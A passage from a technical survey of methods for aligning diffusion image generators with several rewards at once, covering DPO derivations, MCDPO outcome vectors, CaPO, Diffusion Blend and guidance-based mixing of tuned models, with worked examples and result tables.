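*ParetoSlider* (2026) adds a related input, a preference vector with one entry for each reward, to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which was already trained. The original image and text encoders stay frozen, and further training adjusts only small additions to the main network. The standard design feeds the vector into the part of the network that processes the image, and the study compares this with a version that adds tokens to the text, as MIRO does.

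Some released models take quality levels as ordinary words in the prompt. Gu and colleagues mention that Pony Diffusion used scores from an aesthetic ranking model to improve its images, but they doubt that writing scores into the prompt works well, because CLIP's text encoder is not sensitive to numbers. This may be less of a problem for newer models, which often encode prompts with a language model.

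Anima, an anime generator with two billion parameters, takes prompts that begin with quality and safety tags (ComfyUI Wiki, *Anima*). ComfyUI Wiki's *Anima Receives Turbo v1.0 and Aesthetic v1.0* (2026) recommends the opening "masterpiece, best quality, score_7, safe". Users thus request levels of quality and safety in the same prompt that describes the picture. The quality tags are optional in the Aesthetic version because its developers fine-tuned it only on high-quality images.

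## How can one model learn from preferences that conflict across axes?

MIRO and LACON learn from images that each come with quality levels. Human judgements are usually choices between two images made for the same prompt, with no reason recorded. A person may pick the better-looking image even though it leaves out something the prompt asked for, and a generator tuned on that choice learns from the omission as well as the good looks.

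### From choices to an implicit reward

The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns choices into numbers. It assumes that each image has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of image A beating image B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

When two images have equal rewards, each has a 0.5 chance of being chosen over the other. A lead of 1 raises an image's chance to 0.73, and a lead of 2 raises it to 0.88. Researchers can fit a reward model to a set of choices by finding the rewards that make those choices most probable. The usual next step was to train the image model with reinforcement learning, with a penalty for diverging from the original model.

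Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that language models need neither the separate reward model nor the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from the same goal, in which β sets the strength of that penalty. The best possible answer is again the original or "reference" distribution tilted by the reward:

p(x | c) = p_ref(x | c) e^(r(x, c)/β) / Z(c)

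Here Z(c) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt c add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, c) = β log [p(x | c) / p_ref(x | c)] + β log Z(c)

Z(c) is very expensive to compute, because it involves every possible output. But it is the same for A and B, so it disappears from the difference between their rewards:

P(A beats B) = σ(β log [p(A | c) / p_ref(A | c)] − β log [p(B | c) / p_ref(B | c)])

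Every term in the formula now comes from the tuned model or the reference model. DPO adjusts the tuned model until the formula gives the recorded choices a high probability. The quantity β log [p/p_ref] is the implicit reward. If tuning doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, the formula with β = 1 gives A a 0.8 chance of winning. With β = 0.1, the same changes give only 0.53, so the model has to move much further from the reference to give the recorded choices the same probability.

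Each training step raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. The size of the step depends on how badly the implicit reward ranks the pair. If it gives the winner a 0.8 probability of being preferred, the pair gets a weight of 0.2. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

A diffusion model cannot use the formula directly, because it would have to add up every path from noise that ends in the given image. Bram Wallace and colleagues worked around this in 2023 with Diffusion-DPO. As Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Binary Preference*, the method compares whole paths instead of finished images. It then replaces the paths the generator would take with simpler ones, made by adding noise to the two training images, and looks at one noise level at a time. The log-ratio becomes a comparison of prediction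 errors. For an image x with noise ε added, let

Δ(x) = ‖ε − tuned prediction‖² − ‖ε − reference prediction‖²

Training minimises

loss = −log σ(−k [Δ(winner) − Δ(loser)])

where k is β times a factor for the number of steps and the noise level. A negative Δ means that tuning has improved the network's predictions for that image. The implicit reward of an image is thus, up to a factor, the improvement in denoising it.

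The loss also falls when predictions for the losing image get worse, and nothing limits how bad they can become. Meng and colleagues had this problem with their variant of the method, where the term for losing images dominated training and the term for winning images did not stabilize.

### A winner that is worse on one axis

Suppose that A beats B by 1.0 on looks and loses by 0.6 on prompt match. If people weigh the two axes equally, the Bradley-Terry model adds the differences:

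P(A beats B) = σ(1.0 − 0.6) = σ(0.4) = 0.60

Suppose a person picks image A over image B even though A matches the prompt less well. DPO raises the probability of A as a whole and lowers that of B. The single label does not separate A's looks from its prompt match, so the update also pushes the generator towards weaker prompt match.

Jang and colleagues call this a reward conflict and write that it degrades the quality on which the winner is worse. That is right for a single pair, but over a whole training set the outcome depends on how often the winner is worse. If prompt match contributes to people's choices, winners will tend to match the prompt better, and conflicting pairs will weaken the training signal for prompt match without reversing it. The paper's results are consistent with this. When the researchers trained ordinary DPO only on conflicting pairs, all six scores they measured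 still improved slightly.

Another test in the paper uses pairs in which the human label and the aesthetic label disagree. The implicit reward of ordinary DPO came to agree with the aesthetic label on only about 35 per cent of these pairs, which the paper describes as degradation. But the test shows that a single reward cannot represent both preferences, because it can agree with only one label on each pair. The reward therefore agreed with the human label on the other 65 per cent or so, which was the purpose of the training.

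The remedy is to give the generator the outcome vector as an input. In the example, A's is (+1, −1), for a win on looks and a loss on prompt match. B's is (−1, +1), and a tie counts as 0. Multiplying each difference by its label removes the clash:

σ[(+1)(1.0) + (−1)(−0.6)] = σ(1.6) = 0.83

If each axis is a separate contest that follows the Bradley-Terry model, this number is the probability that A won on looks and lost on match, given that each image won one contest. A wins on looks with probability 0.73 and loses on match with probability 0.65, so the probability of both is 0.47. The opposite split, with B winning on looks and A on match, has probability 0.27 × 0.35, or about 0.095. Given a split, the probability that A won on looks is therefore 0.47/(0.47 + 0.095), which is 0.83. This makes A a fairly clear example of "wins on looks, loses on match", although it was a doubtful example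 of "good".

### Training on outcomes

Multi Reward Conditional DPO (MCDPO) uses one network for all the axes, since training a separate generator for each would be slow and the results would still need combining. The network takes as input the outcome vector, whose five entries are the human choice and the four automatic labels described earlier. Jang and colleagues sorted each automatic score into 100 bins and counted two images in the same bin as tied.

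The loss uses every pair in both directions. Write γ for A's outcome vector, so that B's is −γ. Given γ, A should be more probable than B, and given −γ, B should be more probable than A. The paper adds these two requirements together, with each of the four probabilities divided by the reference model's probability for the same image. In the sum, the reference terms cancel. What remains is easier to read if K(x) stands for the contrast between the two inputs:

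K(x) = log p(x | c, γ) − log p(x | c, −γ)

loss = −log σ(β [K(A) − K(B)])

This is again a Bradley-Terry model, and its implicit reward is K. The gradient of K is the difference between two score fields, which guidance follows at generation time. MCDPO therefore trains the difference used for steering, whereas MIRO trains each prediction separately and relies on their difference being accurate.

Ordinary DPO measures every change against the reference model. Because of the cancellation, this loss constrains only the difference between the two inputs, so a drift that affected both equally would not change the loss. Training therefore relies on the starting weights, a low learning rate and a short run of 500 steps to keep the generator close to its original form.

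The researchers tested the implicit rewards by counting how often each ordered two images the same way as the label, and the results fit this account. Guessing would be right half the time. On the aesthetic axis, the "win" prediction alone was right for 50.8 per cent of pairs and the "lose" prediction alone for 53.3 per cent, but the difference between them was right for 66.2 per cent. The gain was smaller on the other axes, and on the human label accuracy rose only from 58.5 to 58.7 per cent. Across the axes, the accuracy of the difference ranged from 55.0 per cent on HPSv2 to 66.2 per cent on aesthetics. The classifier inside this generator therefore only weakly predicts the label for any one pair, although guidance can still add up a weak tendency over many steps.

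Some axes are easier to learn than others, and learning the easy ones can keep the model from learning the rest. All axes share one loss, so once the network can tell two images apart by their looks, σ approaches 1 and the training signal for prompt match shrinks too. Jang and colleagues counter this with reward dropout, which randomly sets individual entries to "tie". They dropped the CLIP label 15 per cent of the time and the other three automatic labels 20 per cent of the time, but always kept the human label. They also use "tie" for missing labels, so it can mean either equal quality or no information, and a user who chooses it is mostly leaving that axis alone.

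Whether an image wins on prompt match depends on the prompt, so the network needs the prompt to make use of that label. The generator's text encoder first converts the outcome vector, written as words such as "win tie", into numbers. MCDPO's context-aware module then combines these numbers with the prompt and the partly formed image through attention, which lets one part of a network draw on information from another. A copy of the generator's existing attention layers feeds the result into the main network alongside the prompt. The module's new layers start at zero, so adding them does not disturb the trained generator.

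Training begins with a supervised warm-up, in which the original network stays frozen while the new parts learn to connect outcome vectors with images through the usual denoising loss. This stage resembles MIRO's training, with wins and losses in place of levels. The preference loss then trains the whole network. The two stages took a total of 16 hours of computing on an A100 graphics processor for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 32 hours for Stable Diffusion XL.

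### Steering from "lose" to "win"

The default sampler combines the push towards the prompt with the push towards quality. Write F(prompt, outcome) for the network's prediction:

guided = F(none, lose) + λ [F(prompt, win) − F(none, lose)]

This takes two network runs per step, as ordinary guidance does. But a single scale λ sets both effects, so anyone who wants higher quality also gets a stronger push towards the prompt. Jang and colleagues therefore give a second version with separate scales:

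guided = F(none, tie) + λ_prompt [F(prompt, tie) − F(none, tie)] + λ_reward [F(prompt, win) − F(prompt, lose)]

The last bracket has the same prompt on both sides and differs only in the outcome. This version needs four runs per step. The win rate is the percentage of prompts for which the tuned generator's image scores higher than the untuned one's, so 50 means no improvement. When the researchers raised the reward scale from 1 to 3, 5 and 7.5, the average win rate rose from 74.5 to 79.1, 79.7 and 79.8. Most of the gain came before the scale reached 3. Even at 7.5, the average was slightly below the default sampler's 81.5, so separate control slightly reduced average performance and required more computation.

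A user can also set each entry of the outcome vector separately, for example to target only attractiveness. But each of the five axes has only three settings, which gives 243 possible vectors, compared with ten million for seven axes with ten levels each. A user therefore can't request "slightly more attractive" through the vector alone. Finer control has to come from adjusting the guidance scale or changing the vector partway through generation.

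Jang and colleagues tested one such schedule on a 50-step sampler. They set looks to "tie" for the first 25 steps, when the layout forms, and to "win" for the last 25. The CLIP win rate rose from 57.6 to 59.6, while the aesthetic win rate fell from 91.9 to 90.6. Setting looks to "win" in the early steps apparently adds little visual appeal, at least as the aesthetic predictor measures it. But a win rate measures how often images improve, not by how much, so the images may have lost more appeal than the small drop suggests.

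A model can also take the balance between objectives as a continuous input. Ren, Xiao and colleagues do this in COS-DPO, which conditions DPO directly on the objectives' weights so that one training run can cover many balances. They use it to tune language models and other machine-learning systems.

More axes would not remove every conflict, because a picture can be good and bad in the same respect. Meng and colleagues worked with painting experts to define 246 pairs of good and bad attributes under seven headings, such as composition and colour relations. A painting may have a strong circular composition, for example, but suffer because nothing interrupts the circle. A single "win" or "lose" label for composition would hide that. They first train an expert generator on 10,277 paintings labelled with such attributes. They then tune the final generator, using the expert's predictions for good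 attributes as the winner and its predictions for bad attributes as the loser. The final generator takes only a prompt, so its users benefit from the finer labels but cannot adjust them.

### How much the outcome vector adds

The main tests of MCDPO used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and prompts from Pick-a-Pic. The average in the table below combines scores from the five reward models introduced earlier and MPS, another model of human preference. Jang and colleagues trained every version in the table on the same number of pairs, 18 per cent of the data.

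| Training method | Aesthetic | CLIP | ImageReward | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random pairs | 62.6 | 60.4 | 62.6 | 66.7 |
| DPO, conflict-free pairs | 84.1 | 62.8 | 79.2 | 78.7 |
| DPO, conflicting pairs only | 57.0 | 56.4 | 56.6 | 59.0 |
| Supervised training on outcomes | 78.3 | 55.4 | 77.0 | 73.2 |
| MCDPO, random pairs | 91.8 | 57.6 | 82.9 | 81.5 |
| MCDPO, conflicting pairs only | 83.2 | 56.0 | 74.0 | 77.0 |

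(Some of the paper's tables print 81.1 for MCDPO's average, but the six win rates in them come to about 81.5.)

The labels conflict in most pairs in these data, so keeping only the pairs on which they agree meant discarding 82 per cent of them. Five labels that agreed only by chance would have conflicted in about 94 per cent of pairs.

The clearest evidence for the outcome vector comes from training only on conflicting pairs, where ordinary DPO averaged 59.0 and MCDPO averaged 77.0. This version of MCDPO was trained on no image that won on every axis, yet it performed well when given "win" for all five. It had evidently learned something about each axis that it could recombine.

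The case for MCDPO is weaker for someone who only wants better images. Removing the conflicting pairs and running ordinary DPO on the rest raised the average from 66.7 to 78.7, about four fifths of MCDPO's improvement. This simpler method beat MCDPO on CLIP (62.8 to 57.6) and nearly matched it on MPS. MCDPO's lead comes from the aesthetic score, HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward. However, filtering requires labels for far more pairs than it uses, and the resulting generator has no controls.

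Part of MCDPO's lead probably comes from the sampler. During sampling, guidance pushed its images from "lose" toward "win", which ordinary DPO cannot do, and the test with separate scales shows that a stronger push can add about five points. The paper does not test MCDPO sampled without any contrast between outcomes, which would separate the effect of training from that of guidance.

Prompt match improved least. On two other prompt collections, PartiPrompts and the HPDv2 test set, MCDPO's CLIP win rates against the untuned generator were only 50.7 and 51.8, which is almost no improvement. Its average win rates were 76.6 and 81.2, and its aesthetic win rates were above 92.

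The gains were also smaller on a stronger generator. On Stable Diffusion XL, MCDPO's win rate averaged 70.7 for Pick-a-Pic prompts, against 64.0 for Diffusion-DPO, and its aesthetic win rate was 63.4, compared with 91.9 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. But MCDPO used only 3 per cent of the training pairs, about 30,000, while the methods it beat used them all. The larger model may have had less room to improve, or may have needed more data.

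Jang and colleagues also used the same conditional method to train specialists, each on one label. The aesthetic specialist had a win rate of 88.1 on its own axis, below MCDPO's 91.8. They suggest that training on the other labels discourages shortcuts that raise one score without improving the picture. When they merged the specialists' weights into one model, its CLIP win rate fell to 32.3, well below the untuned generator's.

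Removing parts of MCDPO shows what each of them does:

- Without reward dropout, the aesthetic win rate rose to 96.0 and CLIP fell to 49.2, as one would expect if the easier axis were crowding out the harder one. The average fell by little more than one point, so it nearly hides the problem.
- Without the context-aware module, the average dropped to 70.1 and CLIP to 45.7, but aesthetics stayed at 90.0. Looks can be judged without the prompt, so that axis had the least to lose.
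- Without the warm-up, performance fell sharply. The warm-up alone was not enough either, and on Stable Diffusion XL it averaged only 55.3.

That last figure and the 73.2 for supervised training in the table suggest that outcomes are worse labels for plain imitation than quality levels are. An image with a high quality level ranks well against a whole collection, while an image marked "win" may only have beaten one very poor image. The preference loss suits outcomes better because it always compares the two images that produced the outcome.

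### Settling the balance during training

Most methods for several axes set the balance between them before anyone uses the generator. Many rely on a trade-off front, which is the set of images that no other image dominates. One image dominates another if it is at least as good on every axis and better on at least one.

An early example is *Parrot* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2024), which uses reinforcement learning with several rewards. It selects the undominated images in each batch, which avoids setting a weight for each reward by hand. *Parrot* also trains a second network to expand the user's prompt. The balance between rewards is only partly fixed, since a reward-related phrase in the prompt can shift it at generation time.

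*Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces CaPO, a version of DPO that needs no human labels. The researchers generated 16 images for each of 100,000 prompts and replaced each image's raw reward on each axis with its average chance of beating the other 15, which put every axis on the same scale from 0 to 1. In each group, they drew winners from the upper front and losers from the matching lower front, which contains the worst images. They then averaged the axes with equal weight and trained the generator so that the gap between the winner's and loser's implicit rewards matched the gap between their averages. A narrow win therefore changes the generator only a little, whereas ordinary DPO keeps widening the gap however narrow the win.

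CaPO's results show that a fixed balance can improve several axes at once. When the researchers tuned Stable Diffusion XL with DPO on looks alone, it won 81.8 per cent of comparisons with the untuned model on looks but only 46.4 per cent on prompt match. With CaPO and three rewards, it won 79.2 per cent on looks, 54.6 per cent on prompt match and 61.2 per cent on general preference. Its GenEval result rose from 55 to 59 per cent.

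In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain that a model far from the Pareto front can improve on several rewards at once, and that conflict between the rewards becomes unavoidable only near the front. Steering controls are therefore most useful for a generator that ordinary tuning has already brought near its limits.

The front also differs from prompt to prompt, because some requests allow much higher scores than others. A single target for all prompts may push the generator to exploit flaws in a reward model when it cannot produce a better image. Ba and colleagues estimate a front for each prompt and move the weaker images' scores towards it, keeping the total distance moved as small as possible. They also count how many images improve on every reward at once, which averages do not show. Their method beat the others on this measure,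 but only 48 per cent of images improved on every reward when there were two, and 17 per cent when there were four.

*BalancedDPO* (Tamboli, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reduces the axes to one label by majority vote. HPSv2, CLIP, PickScore and the aesthetic score each vote for one image in a pair, and the winner becomes the preferred image for DPO training. A vote ignores the scale of each score, so no reward model can dominate by producing larger numbers. It also ignores the size of each win, so an image that is far more attractive loses to one that is slightly better in three other respects. The four votes can also split evenly, which would happen in three pairs out of eight if they were independent. The paper's formula gives a tied pair a label of zero, so the pair has no effect on training, but the accompanying text counts it as a win for the second image.

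Voting worked better than adding up the normalised scores, raising the CLIP win rate on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 42.5 to 78.5 per cent and the aesthetic win rate from 62.2 to 69.4 per cent. These figures are not comparable with MCDPO's, because Tamboli and colleagues generated five images per prompt and used the best one for each score. On Stable Diffusion XL, BalancedDPO won 98 per cent of comparisons on HPSv2 and 88 per cent on CLIP for Pick-a-Pic prompts, but only 44 per cent on aesthetics. This would be expected if the other three scores regularly outvote the aesthetic score, although the aesthetic win rate was 66 per cent on PartiPrompts.

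Reinforcement learning has meanwhile become much faster. *DiffusionART* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that makes several images for a prompt, scores them, and finds the direction in which images with above-average rewards differ from the rest. It then trains the generator to shift its predictions in that direction at every step it took to make the images. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the method matched the GenEval score of an earlier method, Flow-GRPO, in a tenth of the training steps. FLUX-dev scored 0.97 after tuning on GenEval alone, while the untuned model scored 0.67 in the MIRO comparison. Because GenEval was also the training reward, the higher score measures success at a known test more than general faithfulness to prompts. Even so, no generator with adjustable quality inputs comes close to it on GenEval.

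DiffusionART can also train on GenEval, PickScore, CLIP and HPSv2 together by optimising their combined total. For a video generator, Wan and colleagues weighted prompt match, visual quality and motion quality in the ratio 7:2:1. Prompt match rose from 1.1 to 2.1, visual quality from 5.2 to 9.0 and motion quality from 1.9 to 4.2. Prompt match did not rise the most despite having the most weight, though the gains are hard to compare because the three scales differ. A developer has to find suitable weights by trial and error, and each new ratio requires another training run.

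## Can separately tuned models be combined while an image is being made?

Different people have tuned Stable Diffusion for appeal, safety, photographic realism or the look of a particular studio, and many of these versions are available to download. Each has a fixed balance of qualities, but a sampler can run several of them on the same noisy image and mix their predictions, which lets the user set the balance after training.

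### What the difference between two models means

As in the derivation of DPO, an ideal tuned model samples from the base distribution tilted by a reward. Without the prompt, this is

p_tuned(x) = p_base(x) e^(r(x)/β) / Z

A sampler needs the same relation for a noisy image z. The probability of z is a sum over clean pictures x, in which each term is the probability of x times the probability that added noise turns x into z. Doing this sum for the tuned model gives

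p_tuned(z) = p_base(z) × E[e^(r(x)/β) | z] / Z

Here E[… | z] is an average over the clean pictures that z could become under the base model. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient gives

tuned score field − base score field = ∇ log E[e^(r(x)/β) | z]

Cheng, Doudi and colleagues (2026) proved this identity in *Diffusion Blend*. Its right side is the gradient of a reward for unfinished images. Multiplying the logarithm by β puts it on the same scale as the original reward. If a noisy image is equally likely to become a picture with reward 1 or one with reward 0, its own reward is then 0.62 for β = 1 and 0.93 for β = 0.1. When the penalty for leaving the base model is weak, an unfinished image's reward is therefore close to that of the best picture it could become.

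Subtracting the two predictions therefore gives a reward gradient at every noise level, without needing a reward model that can judge half-finished images. The identity assumes that tuning has reached its theoretical optimum. Real training only approximates that optimum, so Lu and colleagues treat the difference between two tuned models as an empirical direction that needs testing.

### Turning one tuned model up or down

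The simplest use of this difference is a strength control for a single tuned model. Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*, which they presented at an ICML 2026 workshop, use the rule

prediction = base + w × (tuned − base)

Setting w = 0 gives the base model, and w = 1 gives the tuned one. Values in between weaken the tuning, and values above 1 strengthen it. Raising the ratio of the tuned distribution to the base one to the power w changes the factor applied to the base distribution from e^(r/β) to e^(wr/β), which is what training with a penalty of β/w would have produced. The user can therefore adjust the effective penalty without retraining.

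Jin and colleagues checked this on a distribution of single numbers, with 70 per cent of its mass around −2.5 and the rest around 2.5. The reward was 0.1x and β was 0.3. According to the formula, tuning should raise the share of the cluster around 2.5 from 30 to about 70 per cent, and setting w = 2 should raise it to about 93 per cent. The samples closely matched the predicted curves at the scales they tried.

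The image experiments used a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained with reinforcement learning to draw legible text. Accuracy here measures how closely the text in the picture matches the requested words.

| Scale w | Text accuracy (%) | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 54.3 | 5.40 |
| 0.4 | 78.5 | 5.28 |
| 1 (tuned model) | 88.6 | 5.20 |
| 2.8 | 93.0 | 5.00 |

Going from w = 1 to w = 2.8 reduced visual appeal as much as the original tuning did, but it added only 4.4 points of accuracy, compared with 34.3 from the original tuning. Gains beyond w = 1 were also small on other tasks. A model tuned on GenEval rose from 93.2 to 94.4 at w = 1.4. A model tuned to make images that compress poorly reached its highest compression ratio at w = 1.6 and had lost most of the extra gain by w = 3.

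The theory does not fully explain these results. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that GRPO, the algorithm used to tune the text and GenEval models, does not target the tilted distribution that the derivation assumes. *DeRaDiff* (Manujith et al., 2026) reports that a related method closely approximates models tuned from scratch at different penalty strengths. A developer could use this method to find a good strength without training a model for each candidate.

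### Which parts are fixed and which are free

Written for predictions, the general rule of Lu and colleagues is

prediction = anchor + w₁ (favoured₁ − unfavoured₁) + w₂ (favoured₂ − unfavoured₂) + …

Methods differ in which models can fill these places. Cheng and colleagues use one tuned model per reward and always subtract the base model. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Jiang, Wen and Liu, 2026) trains one model on winning images and another on losing ones. Contrastive Gradient Guidance, by Lu and colleagues, allows any compatible model in any of the places.

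| Method | Anchor | Favoured side | Unfavoured side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality scores or outcomes as inputs | One generator | The same generator, asked for high quality | The same generator, asked for low quality |
| Reinforcement learning guidance | Base model | Tuned model | Base model |
| Diffusion Blend | Base model | One tuned model per reward | Base model |
| Paired modules | Base model or another tuned version | Model trained on winners | Model trained on losers |
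| Contrastive Gradient Guidance | Any compatible model | Any compatible model | Any compatible model |

Methods that always subtract the base model can suppress what a tuned model has learned as well as amplify it, because a negative w pushes away from the tuned model. Lu and colleagues describe these methods as only able to amplify, which is true of how people have used them, but they suppress artistic styles with a negative w themselves. A contrast between two tuned models A and B is also a combination of two contrasts with the base model, since it equals (A − base) − (B − base). The practical advance is to make use of models with unwanted traits and to apply several contrasts at once.

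### Blending one model per reward

Diffusion Blend starts by tuning the base model separately for each reward, with the same β every time. The user then chooses weights that add up to one, and the sampler averages the predictions:

prediction = w₁ × tuned₁ + w₂ × tuned₂ + …

The aim is to imitate a model tuned for the combined reward w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …. By the identity above, that model would differ from the base model by a "control term", the gradient of log E[e^(combined reward/β) | z]. Each separately tuned model gives only the control term for its own reward, and in general these terms do not add up to the control term for the combined reward.

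Separately tuned models could be blended exactly if the average of the exponentiated reward could be replaced by the exponential of the average reward. Taking the logarithm would then leave E[r(x) | z]/β, the average reward divided by β. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so the models' terms would add up. Cheng and colleagues make this swap as an approximation. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and Zou, 2026) reports that methods for fusing separately tuned models generally need reward values or gradients, or an approximation.

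The approximation can rank noisy images in the wrong order. Suppose that β is 0.1, both weights are 0.5, and a noisy image is equally likely to become either of two pictures. One scores 1 on appeal and 0 on prompt match, and the other scores 0 and 1. Both pictures have a combined reward of 0.5, so the noisy image's correct value is 0.5. But each tuned model gives it a value of 0.93, because the picture that scores 1 on that model's reward dominates the calculation, and the blend therefore gives it 0.93 too. A second noisy image that is certain to score 0.7 on both axes has a value of 0.7 by either calculation, so the blend wrongly ranks it below the first.

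By Hölder's inequality, a blend with positive weights that add up to one never undervalues a noisy image. It overvalues noisy images that could become good in one respect or the other but not both. This error disappears as the image takes shape and its possible outcomes converge.

Cheng and colleagues derived an upper bound on the error from swapping the average and the exponential. The bound grows as the possible rewards of an unfinished image spread out and as β shrinks. They warn that the method might fail when β is very small. Their main experiments used β = 0.1 with rewards between about −2 and 2, so the exponent r/β could range from −20 to 20. The approximation may be inaccurate over such a wide range, so it has to be justified by experimental results.

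The same reasoning makes it possible to control distance from the base model, using Jin and colleagues' formula. In tests with a model tuned on ImageReward, the average reward closely matched that of models retrained for each distance. Some settings above 1 also corrected object colours that the retrained model got wrong.

### Comparison with retraining and with averaged weights

Cheng and colleagues compared Diffusion Blend with models they tuned individually for each balance and with "rewarded soups", a method by Alexandre Ramé and colleagues that averages the tuned networks' weights into one network. All versions used Stable Diffusion 1.5. ImageReward measured prompt match, and another model, VILA, measured visual appeal. The team trained on 25 prompts about coloured objects and tested on 1,000 similar ones.

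The table gives the combined reward for each balance, calculated from the two published scores.

| Weight on prompt match | Base model | Tuned for this balance | Diffusion Blend | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.16 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | −0.18 | 0.24 | 0.24 | −0.08 |
| 0.8 | −0.20 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.14 |

Diffusion Blend achieved at least 92 per cent of the improvement from individual tuning at every setting, while averaging the models' weights achieved between 24 and 65 per cent. At all three settings, though, the blend scored lower on prompt match than the individually tuned model and at least as high on appeal. With a weight of 0.2 on prompt match, for example, both scored 0.38 on appeal, but the blend scored 0.05 on prompt match and the individually tuned model scored 0.24.

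The effect of a given weight, such as 0.5, also depends on how the developer scales the rewards. Cheng and colleagues stretched VILA's range from [0, 1] to [−2, 2] so that it would count about as much as ImageReward.

Averaging models' weights would give the same result as averaging their predictions if a network's output changed in proportion to its weights. Jiang and colleagues note that this is nearly true while a tuned network stays close to the base model. The large gap in the table suggests that reinforcement learning had moved these networks too far from the base model for this to hold. The relative gap grew with more rewards. When Cheng and colleagues combined two, three and four rewards equally, Diffusion Blend's average gain per reward was 0.46, 0.45 and 0.41, while the gain from averaged weights was 0.14, 0.07 and 0.05.

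Diffusion Blend also did better when the goals were directly opposed. Cheng and colleagues combined visual appeal with a reward for small JPEG files, which favours smooth pictures with little detail. With both goals weighted equally, the combined reward was 0.59 for the blend and 0.16 for averaged model weights.

The evidence is weaker for larger generators. On Stable Diffusion XL, Cheng and colleagues tuned and tested with a single prompt, "an orange colored sandwich". Blending the two tuned models equally gave a score of 0.55 on appeal, between their individual scores of 0.70 and 0.42. Averaging the models' weights gave 0.27, lower than either model alone. In all these tests, the scores came from the same reward models used for tuning.

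### Running only one model at each step

Blending two models takes two network runs per step, and each further reward adds another. Average time per image rose from 5.46 seconds for the base model to 11.11 seconds for the blend. Cheng and colleagues avoid the extra runs by picking one model at random at each step, with probabilities equal to the user's weights. With a weight of 0.2 on prompt match, the prompt-match model runs in about a fifth of the steps.

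This works because each step is small. Each step follows only one model, but over many steps the random choices average out, and the image changes almost as if it had followed the blend throughout. Cheng and colleagues proved that with infinitely small steps and fresh noise at each one, random selection and blending produce the same distribution of images. In the tests with the three balances, the random version had combined rewards of 0.30, 0.23 and 0.29, almost the same as the blend's, and took 5.64 seconds per image.

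With fewer steps, the mix of models depends more on chance. A model with a weight of 0.2 runs on four of 20 steps on average, but two or six would not be unusual. Which steps it runs on probably matters too, because layout forms early. The shortcut is therefore poorly suited to generators that need only a handful of steps. It also can't exaggerate a tuned model beyond w = 1 or subtract an unwanted one, because both require negative weights and a model can't have a negative chance of running.

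### Training separately on winners and losers

Jiang and colleagues began with a different problem, DPO's tendency to overfit when training runs too long. They demonstrated it with a small model of points in eight clusters, four of which they labelled good. DPO distorted the distribution, and long training made it collapse onto fewer clusters. To avoid this, they tune the model only slightly and amplify the change during sampling.

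Their first method, preference-guided diffusion, applies the same formula as Jin and colleagues to a lightly tuned DPO model. Their second replaces DPO with two models that learn by ordinary denoising, one from the winning images in a preference collection and one from the losing images:

prediction = base + w × (winner model − loser model)

Each model learns only to imitate its own set of images, whereas DPO also rewards worse predictions for losing images. Sampling then steers away from losing images by an amount the user can adjust. Jiang and colleagues show that this training matches the DPO gradient without its extra weight on badly ranked pairs. Removing that weight could make the language model of Rafailov and colleagues degenerate, but their training, unlike this one, still directly lowered the probability of losing answers.

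The results on Pick-a-Pic and PartiPrompts are win rates against the untuned generator, averaged over six automatic scores.

| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 63.8 | 65.2 |
| Preference-guided diffusion | 63.7 | 70.3 |
| Winner and loser models | 68.8 | 70.8 |

Jiang and colleagues write that both methods consistently outperform Diffusion-DPO, but on the smaller generator, preference-guided diffusion only matches it. Diffusion-KTO, which also tunes from preferences, scored 69.9 on that generator, slightly more than the winner and loser models.

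Lu and colleagues give separate evidence that the loser model is useful. On Stable Diffusion XL, they contrasted a model trained on preferred images with the base model and got an average PickScore of 22.33. Replacing the base model with the loser model, which was trained on rejected images, raised the score to 22.43, about the same as a DPO model's 22.41.

The winner and loser models can also improve generators that other people have tuned. When Jiang and colleagues added them to a version of Stable Diffusion XL tuned with SPO, a method that also trains reward models, its average win rate rose from 76.9 to 82.2. All the generators in these tests shared a base model and were tuned on similar preference data, so it is unclear how well the contrast would transfer to a generator with a very different purpose.

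The best guidance scale varies greatly between models. Jiang and colleagues found that scores rose up to a scale of about 6 and then fell, though they fell less for models trained for fewer steps. Lu and colleagues chose a default of 0.75 for Stable Diffusion XL, and found that no scale worked better than 1 for a released Diffusion-KTO model. A lightly tuned model differs little from its base, so the difference has to be amplified more. A slider from 0 to 10 would therefore need to be calibrated separately for each model.

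Preference-guided diffusion doubles the running time, and contrasting winner and loser models requires three networks. Jiang and colleagues trained a single network to reproduce the combined result of the three, and it produced the best image more often than any other method in their comparison. A network trained this way is fast, but its guidance scale is fixed during training and can't be adjusted when generating an image.

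### Using unwanted models as the unfavoured side

Contrastive Gradient Guidance steers images away from a trait by subtracting models that show it, which are easier to find than models that reliably avoid it. To move images towards photography, for example, Lu and colleagues contrast RealVisXL, a photorealistic version of Stable Diffusion XL, with Animagine XL, an anime version.

The first experiment tested whether small training sets could produce usable contrasts. It used two copies of each of 1,000 images from Pick-a-Pic, one with the red channel multiplied by 1.5 and one with it halved. A "red" model was trained on the first set of copies and a "non-red" model on the second. For purple, the red and blue channels were changed together. Each model took 1,000 training steps on one graphics processor.

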